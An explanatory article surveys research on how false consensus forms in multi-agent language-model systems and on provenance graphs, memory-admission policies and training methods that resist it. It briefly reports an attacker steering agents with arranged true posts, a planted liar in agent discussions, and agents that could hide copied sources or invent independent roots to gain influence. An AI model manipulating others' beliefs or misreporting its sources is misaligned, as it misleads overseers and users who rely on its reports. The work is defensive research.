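Three observers with no evidence of their own were more cautious than the participants. After reading the finished GPT-5.5 discussions that included a liar, they reached a false majority in 18 stories, compared with 51 for the participants, and were right about as often as the participants were. When observers joined the discussion, false majorities fell by 90% across the whole group, but correct majorities also became less common. Yan and colleagues treat this as limiting the damage without correcting the error. The observers' caution seems mostly justified, because two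 explanations fit the evidence equally well.

Reviewers that rely on the same material as the first agents can make the same mistake. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* describes an experiment in which five agents read one feed of true posts that an attacker had arranged to suggest a rumour. A majority vote of the five accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the models. A judge that reread the feed along with the agents' reports accepted 58% to 70%. Neither the vote nor the judge used evidence from outside the feed.

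### What the factor of 17.2 measures

Two much-quoted figures for ordinary work show far stronger error amplification, but they don't measure how a belief spreads. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The figure for agents that all talk to each other is 7.8. The independent agents exchanged no messages before a final step combined their outputs, so none of them could adopt another's mistake.

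The numbers can't be ratios of failure rates either, although the paper's first version defined them that way. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and independent teams on 37.0%, which gives

63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18

Even a team that failed every task would score only 100/53.4 = 1.87. For teams with a coordinator, the ratio is 1.01.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes the figures next to a theorem that also rules out this reading. If a team of n agents fails whenever at least one of them makes an error, it can fail at most n times as often as a single agent. Four agents that each err 5% of the time would produce a failure in

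1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

of cases, or 3.7 times as often as one agent. The teams behind the figure of 17.2 had three or four members.

In the revised version, Kim and colleagues call the figures "trace-level" and explain that they come from analysing the tokens in records of the agents' work. These records can contain many errors that never affect the final answer. They also used one figure for each way of organising a team and applied it to every model and every kind of task. The first version reported that this amplification did more harm on tasks with many software tools, but after Kim and colleagues added two more sets of tasks, that effect was indistinguishable from zero.

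The paper's other measurements are more useful here because nobody planted the errors. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents, while teams in which a coordinator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer on average. This is some evidence that communication can correct ordinary mistakes, which agrees with Jamshidi's results when there was no attack.

Fewer factual errors did not lead to more completed tasks overall. Teams with a coordinator succeeded 46.3% of the time, about as often as single agents, and took nearly four times as many turns. On financial analysis, where agents could divide the work, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the rate fell from 57% to 28%.

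## Recording where a belief came from

Yan and colleagues could follow one witness's lie through a discussion because they traced each statement back to the testimony behind it. Most teams of agents keep no such record, and Bara proved that it cannot be reliably reconstructed from the reports alone. But the software that runs the agents can record what each agent read before writing.

### Provenance graphs

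Such a record can be a provenance graph. Under Bara's definition, its nodes can be observations, datasets, documents, searches, models, agents or reports. A link from a document to a report means that information from the document was available to the agent that wrote the report. The graph has no cycles, because each new version of a report is a separate node and can only derive from things that already existed.

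Suppose five agents report that a shipment of medicine is contaminated. Their reports trace back to two original sources, a laboratory test and a hospital's record of patients who fell ill.

| Report | Made from | Evidence roots |
|---|---|---|
| A | Laboratory test | Test |
| B | Report A | Test |
| C | Laboratory test | Test |
| D | Hospital record | Record |
| E | Reports B and D | Test, record |

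Take an even prior and let each report, by itself, be right 80% of the time, so that it multiplies the odds by 4. Naive fusion gives 4⁵, or odds of 1,024 to 1. An aggregator with the graph can drop B, which derives only from A, and E, which derives only from B and D. That leaves two readings of the test and one of the hospital record. If the errors of A and C have a correlation of 0.5, their agreement multiplies the odds by 6 instead of 16. D is independent of both and multiplies them by 4:

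6 × 4 = 24

The belief is 24/25, or 0.96. The chance of error is 1 in 25, while naive fusion puts it at 1 in 1,025.

The graph doesn't contain the correlation of 0.5, so somebody has to measure it, for example by giving the agents test reports with known results. A list of roots without the links would be even less useful. It would show that A, B and C all go back to the laboratory test, but not that B's author never saw the test, so an aggregator might count three readings instead of two.

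The links also help when a source turns out to be wrong. If the laboratory withdraws its test, the aggregator can follow the links to A, B, C and E and discard them. Only D remains, and the belief falls to 0.80. An aggregator without links might delete report A and keep the other four, which still give odds of 256 to 1 under naive fusion.

A complete record also includes sources that agents checked without finding support for the claim. In *Split the Labor*, Wu considers sources that assert a claim 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, with a prior of 0.2. The claim's probability is 0.39 if two out of three sources assert it, but about 0.001 if two out of six do, because four sources that would normally have confirmed a true claim did not. An aggregator that receives only the positive reports can't distinguish these cases. The calculation assumes that every source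 had the chance to confirm the claim, which isn't true of a web page that no agent opened.

### When a stored conclusion comes back as evidence

Evidence is hardest to track in shared memory. An agent may retrieve a note weeks after it was stored and be unable to tell whether it records an observation or a conclusion drawn from earlier notes. If the agent then stores its own conclusion, the next search finds two notes that agree, even though the second was based on the first.

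Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, measured how much harm this does to one agent working alone, using 190 questions and four memory programs. For each question, they planted in memory an old answer that was wrong for that question. The agent either stored it once, retrieved it six times, or retrieved it six times and stored a new note based on it each time. Every memory then received the same verified correction. After 30 further searches that stored nothing, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the question.

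Repeatedly retrieving the old answer did not lower the accuracy of the final answers, which was 98%, the same as when the agent had stored the old answer only once. When the agent also stored new notes, accuracy fell to between 64% and 68%, and 20% to 23% of the final answers repeated the old one. The notes had crowded the correction out of the search results. Before the correction, the old answer and its descendants made up about 40% of the results (weighted by rank and similarity) without new notes and 93% with them. After the correction, their share was still about two thirds, and it hardly changed over the 30 searches.

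After the search, the proposed remedy keeps one record from each family of notes with a common origin, excludes records that a verified correction has replaced, and tells the model to prefer verified facts. It then checks the answer against those facts. Averaged over the memories with and without new notes, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% for DeepSeek and from 78.2% to 91.6% for another model, Kimi K2.6.

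Most of this gain came from giving the model the correct answer. When the remedy only limited each family to one record and excluded outdated records, DeepSeek's accuracy was 63.7%, far below its accuracy with no remedy. Adding the verified evidence raised it to 91.2%. In a separate test where the correction was missing or unreliable, the full remedy lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. The benchmark also supplied the family labels, which a real memory program would have to record.

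### Deciding what to store

Another approach is to check a claim before it enters the shared memory. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of six agents that shared one memory for six rounds. The agents read invented sources, searched the memory and proposed claims, and a policy determined which claims to admit. Another agent then answered a question using only the shared memory. The researchers ran 100 set-ups with each of four models: Claude Opus 5 and three smaller open models.

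When the store held one false belief and no true one, the last agent repeated the false belief in 97% to 99% of cases. It had no other source, so it could only have done better by declining to answer. With one true belief beside the false one, it gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and mentioned both answers in another 29%. With three or more false beliefs against one true one, the share of purely false answers rose to 42%.

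The table gives the percentage of proposed claims that each policy admitted, as a range over the four models.

| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100 | 100 |
| Let a model judge each claim | 33–100 | 32–100 |
| Require two sources, after merging near-copies | 12–31 | 5–13 |
| Require a recent authoritative source and no contradiction | 12–16 | 13–48 |

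Requiring two sources kept out a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones, probably because many true claims had only one source. Requiring an authoritative source worked best. With that rule, the last agent gave a false answer in 6% to 9% of cases, compared with 32% to 47% when the store accepted everything.

However, that policy depends on accurate labels. The last agent never adopted a reworded copy of a false claim when it was labeled as coming from a web page, but adopted it 70% of the time when it was labeled as coming from an official register. The two-source rule caught word-for-word copies but missed most reworded ones.

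Li, Wang and colleagues also tested the two-source rule with perfect information about which sources were copies, which no real policy would have. The rule then rejected every copy, reworded or not, whether the claim was true or false. But this information did not show whether the sources were right, and when the two sources were independent, the rule admitted the claim in 95% of set-ups where it was false and 90% of those where it was true.

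In another test, the agents could write to the store but not read it. With Claude Opus 5, the number of proposed claims fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per set-up, so about three quarters of what the agents proposed had depended on reading the store. But the number of false claims that entered the store only fell from 28 to 27. When the agents reused stored beliefs, they had mostly added agreement with falsehoods that were already in their sources. This extra agreement didn't affect which claims were admitted, because the store accepted everything in this test, but it could matter under a policy that counts a claim's supporters.

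### Summaries that leave out a disagreement

A false consensus can also arise because a summary omits the evidence against it. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens between workers and a lead agent. They took 11 tasks in which agents review a company's documents and report warning signs, and created 73 conflicts by changing figures in some documents to contradict others. For example, two documents might give different revenues for the same year.

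Three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, each did every task twice under three arrangements, with about the same budget. In the first, one agent worked alone. In the second, a lead agent could choose whether to use workers, and in the third, the lead had to leave all the reading to workers. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that reached each stage.

| Stage | One agent | Workers optional | Workers required |
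|---|---|---|---|
| The agents between them had read both figures | 50 | 63 | 69 |
| The lead had both figures | 50 | 55 | 24 |
| The final report contained both figures | 18 | 26 | 16 |
| The final report correctly flagged the conflict | 16 | 24 | 13 |

Teams with required workers read the most but flagged the fewest conflicts. When the workers had collectively read both conflicting figures, their reports included both only 35% of the time. A worker could summarise its own documents accurately and still leave out the number that contradicted another worker's.

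The difference between 16% and 13% could be due to chance, but another comparison supports the same conclusion. When one worker had read both figures, the teams flagged 34% of the conflicts and single agents flagged 23% of the same ones. When the figures were split between workers, the teams flagged 10% and single agents 19%. Lost figures account for only some of the missed conflicts. Single agents had both figures in half of all cases but flagged only 16% of the conflicts, so they must have overlooked many contradictions between documents they had read.

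A link from each summary to its documents would let the lead agent check the original figures, but when the summaries seem to agree, the lead has little reason to check. It might help more if workers passed on important figures with their sources attached, so that a program could compare the figures.

### Turning lineage into weights

After an aggregator identifies which reports share a source, it still has to weight them. Wu's rule in *Split the Labor* applies the formula for the effective number of reports within each block of reports that share an origin. In the medicine shipment example, report E has two roots, but it can go in only one block because blocks can't overlap. If E joins A, B and C and the correlation r is 0.5, those four reports count as 4/(1 + 0.5 × 3) = 1.6 independent reports. D adds one more, for a total of 2.6.

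*Consensus Is Not Evidence*, an anonymous conference submission from 2026, handles partial overlap more directly. As Shao and colleagues describe its discount, each report gets a weight of

1 / (1 + 2o)

where o is the sum of its overlaps with all the other reports. The overlap of two reports is the number of sources they share divided by the number they have between them. Report A overlaps fully with B and C and by half with E, so o is 2.5 and A's weight is 1/6. B and C have the same weight, D has 1/2 and E has 1/5, for a total of 1.2.

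| Rule | Worth in independent reports | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fusion | 5 | 0.999 |
| Wu's blocks | 2.6 | 0.97 |
| Full graph with the measured correlation | 2.3 | 0.96 |
| One report per root | 2 | 0.94 |
| Overlap discount | 1.2 | 0.84 |

The overlap discount is too cautious here. An agent could also weaken a true report by repeating it, because one report has a weight of 1, but two identical copies have a combined weight of 2/3 and three have 3/5.

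Shao and colleagues found the same excessive caution when they adapted the discount to their questions with two sources and six reports. The adapted discount counted three agreeing reports from one source as 0.6 of a report, when the correct count ranged from 1 for full dependence to 3 for none. It came closer to the correct posterior than naive fusion did when the dependence was 0.6 or 1, but not when it was 0 or 0.3. This result doesn't show how well the original submission's complete system works, because the submission tested that system on reports with partly overlapping documents and scored the accuracy and confidence of the answers.

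Wu's discount has even less evidence behind it. Wu never fitted the correlation r or tested how blocks are formed. The paper's experiments come from a system that identifies the reasons for past outcomes in a company's records. That system combines sources by a vote with hand-chosen weights, and the comparison of ways to read the sources used only 33 cases.

*Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) describes a program for handling memories whose sources nobody recorded. For each question, the program infers which retrieved memories share a source and treats those memories as redundant. Such a program has to rely on clues, which may be absent or misleading.

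### Training models to use lineage

A model can also learn to do the weighting itself. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on artificial yes-or-no questions. Each prompt gave the prior, every source's past record, the links between reports, and whether each report contained a new observation or relayed an old one. A program could calculate the correct posterior from this information.

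Ordinary training used individual prompts paired with their correct posteriors. The new method added comparisons between prompts. It penalised a model if its belief changed when only relayed reports arrived, or if the effect of a new observation depended on how many relays came before it. It also penalised belief changes caused only by reordering the evidence.

Huang and colleagues then gave each model a question followed by eight relayed reports that should not have changed its belief. After ordinary training, Qwen's belief moved by 1.01 in log-odds on average, enough to move a belief from 0.50 to 0.73. With the new method, it moved by 0.09, or from 0.50 to 0.52. The typical error in responding to new evidence also fell, from 0.68 to 0.40. Phi improved by similar amounts.

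A model that ignored all new reports would also pass the test with eight relays, so Huang and colleagues compared relays with new observations that had the same author and displayed result. After ordinary training, Qwen's beliefs differed between the two by only 3% of the correct amount. The new method raised this to 78%. However, it used 13 versions of each question in training, while the ordinary method used seven, so some of the gain may come from more varied prompts. The models also received the links ready-made, and nobody has shown that the skill carries over to real documents.

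Search agents usually have to work out for themselves which pages share a source. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 real answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao. All had passed the service's own correctness check, but 33.2% cited several web pages that traced back to the same original source. Training that rewards only correct answers would not discourage such citations.

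The researchers therefore built a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. It checks, in order, whether an answer cites a relevant document, whether it has several sources, whether those sources are independent, and how it handles agreement or conflict between them. The score is the number of the first failed check, from 1 to 6, or 7 if the answer passes them all. The researchers made 1,160 test cases by rewriting answers to real searches and sometimes adding documents. A small version of the reward model gave exactly the right score on 83.9% of them.

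When Zhao and colleagues used this score to train an agent that wrote answers from fixed search results, the agent's average score from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of its answers scoring 5 or more rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. The score measures how well an answer uses its sources, and the training included no reward for being correct. The training could also teach an agent to present reprints as independent sources, because no honest answer can score above 3 when all the pages have one root. Zhao and colleagues recognised this risk and grouped their test questions by the highest score an honest answer could get.

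### What the record can't show

Two recorded roots may have a common cause that nobody recorded. Suppose the laboratory and the hospital both relied on the same wrong batch number. The graph would show two separate roots, but their errors would be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, one report on each root justifies odds of 6 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. Bara's examples are sensors that share interference from their surroundings and datasets that sample the same people.

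Agents can also leave out or falsify their sources. Bara points out that if independent evidence counts for more, an agent gains influence by hiding what it copied, and a group of agents can invent roots that appear separate. Agents also omit sources without any such motive. In the shared-memory tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, the agents running Qwen never declared that a claim relied on a stored belief. The software's log showed which beliefs agents had retrieved, but not which of them a new claim repeated.

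A report may include knowledge from its model's training. If report B includes such knowledge about an earlier contamination at the same factory, it contains evidence that A lacks, and the aggregator loses that evidence by dropping B. If the same model wrote A and C, a false belief from its training can affect both. The graph can include the model as a node linked to both reports, but this doesn't show what the model added to either one.

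Even an accurate graph leaves the weights open, as Bara's tests showed when agents misread one memo in the same way.

### Costs and privacy

Reading each source separately makes provenance easy to record, but it takes at least one model call per source and prevents the model from comparing sources. Zhang and colleagues' split figures show how much harm this can do. Wu recommends putting all the sources into one prompt when they are few, similarly reliable and undisputed. Recording provenance is more worthwhile when sources vary in quality, a wrong answer would have serious consequences, or someone will later have to explain the decision.

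Provenance records can reveal information that people have good reason to keep private. A journalist, for example, may want to show that two reports come from different people without naming either person. Bara suggests that cryptography could let participants prove that their sources don't overlap without disclosing them. This remains an open problem, and such a proof would not rule out an unrecorded common cause.

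Shared memory must also respect permissions and requests for deletion. *GateMem* (2026) introduces a test of both for memory shared by people with different roles, and reports that current designs are brittle even when they do well on ordinary tests of recall. A provenance graph makes deletion more thorough because it shows which notes derive from a deleted document. The links in the graph also need protection, because a link from a manager's note to an employee's medical file reveals that the manager used the file, even to a reader who can't open it.

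### Official guidance

The Australian government's industry department funded the August 2026 report on multi-agent risks by Reid and colleagues. The report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to any action. It describes controls that organisations can choose from, such as having agents give their first answers privately and varying the order in which they speak, to reduce conformity.

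Reid and colleagues argue that the available controls depend on who governs the agents: one organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or, in open environments, no central authority. The same division applies to provenance. A company can make its own agents log everything they read. Several companies would need a common format and a way to check each other's records, although each may have commercial reasons to conceal its sources. On the open web, an agent often finds a page with no record and has to infer the page's origin from the text.
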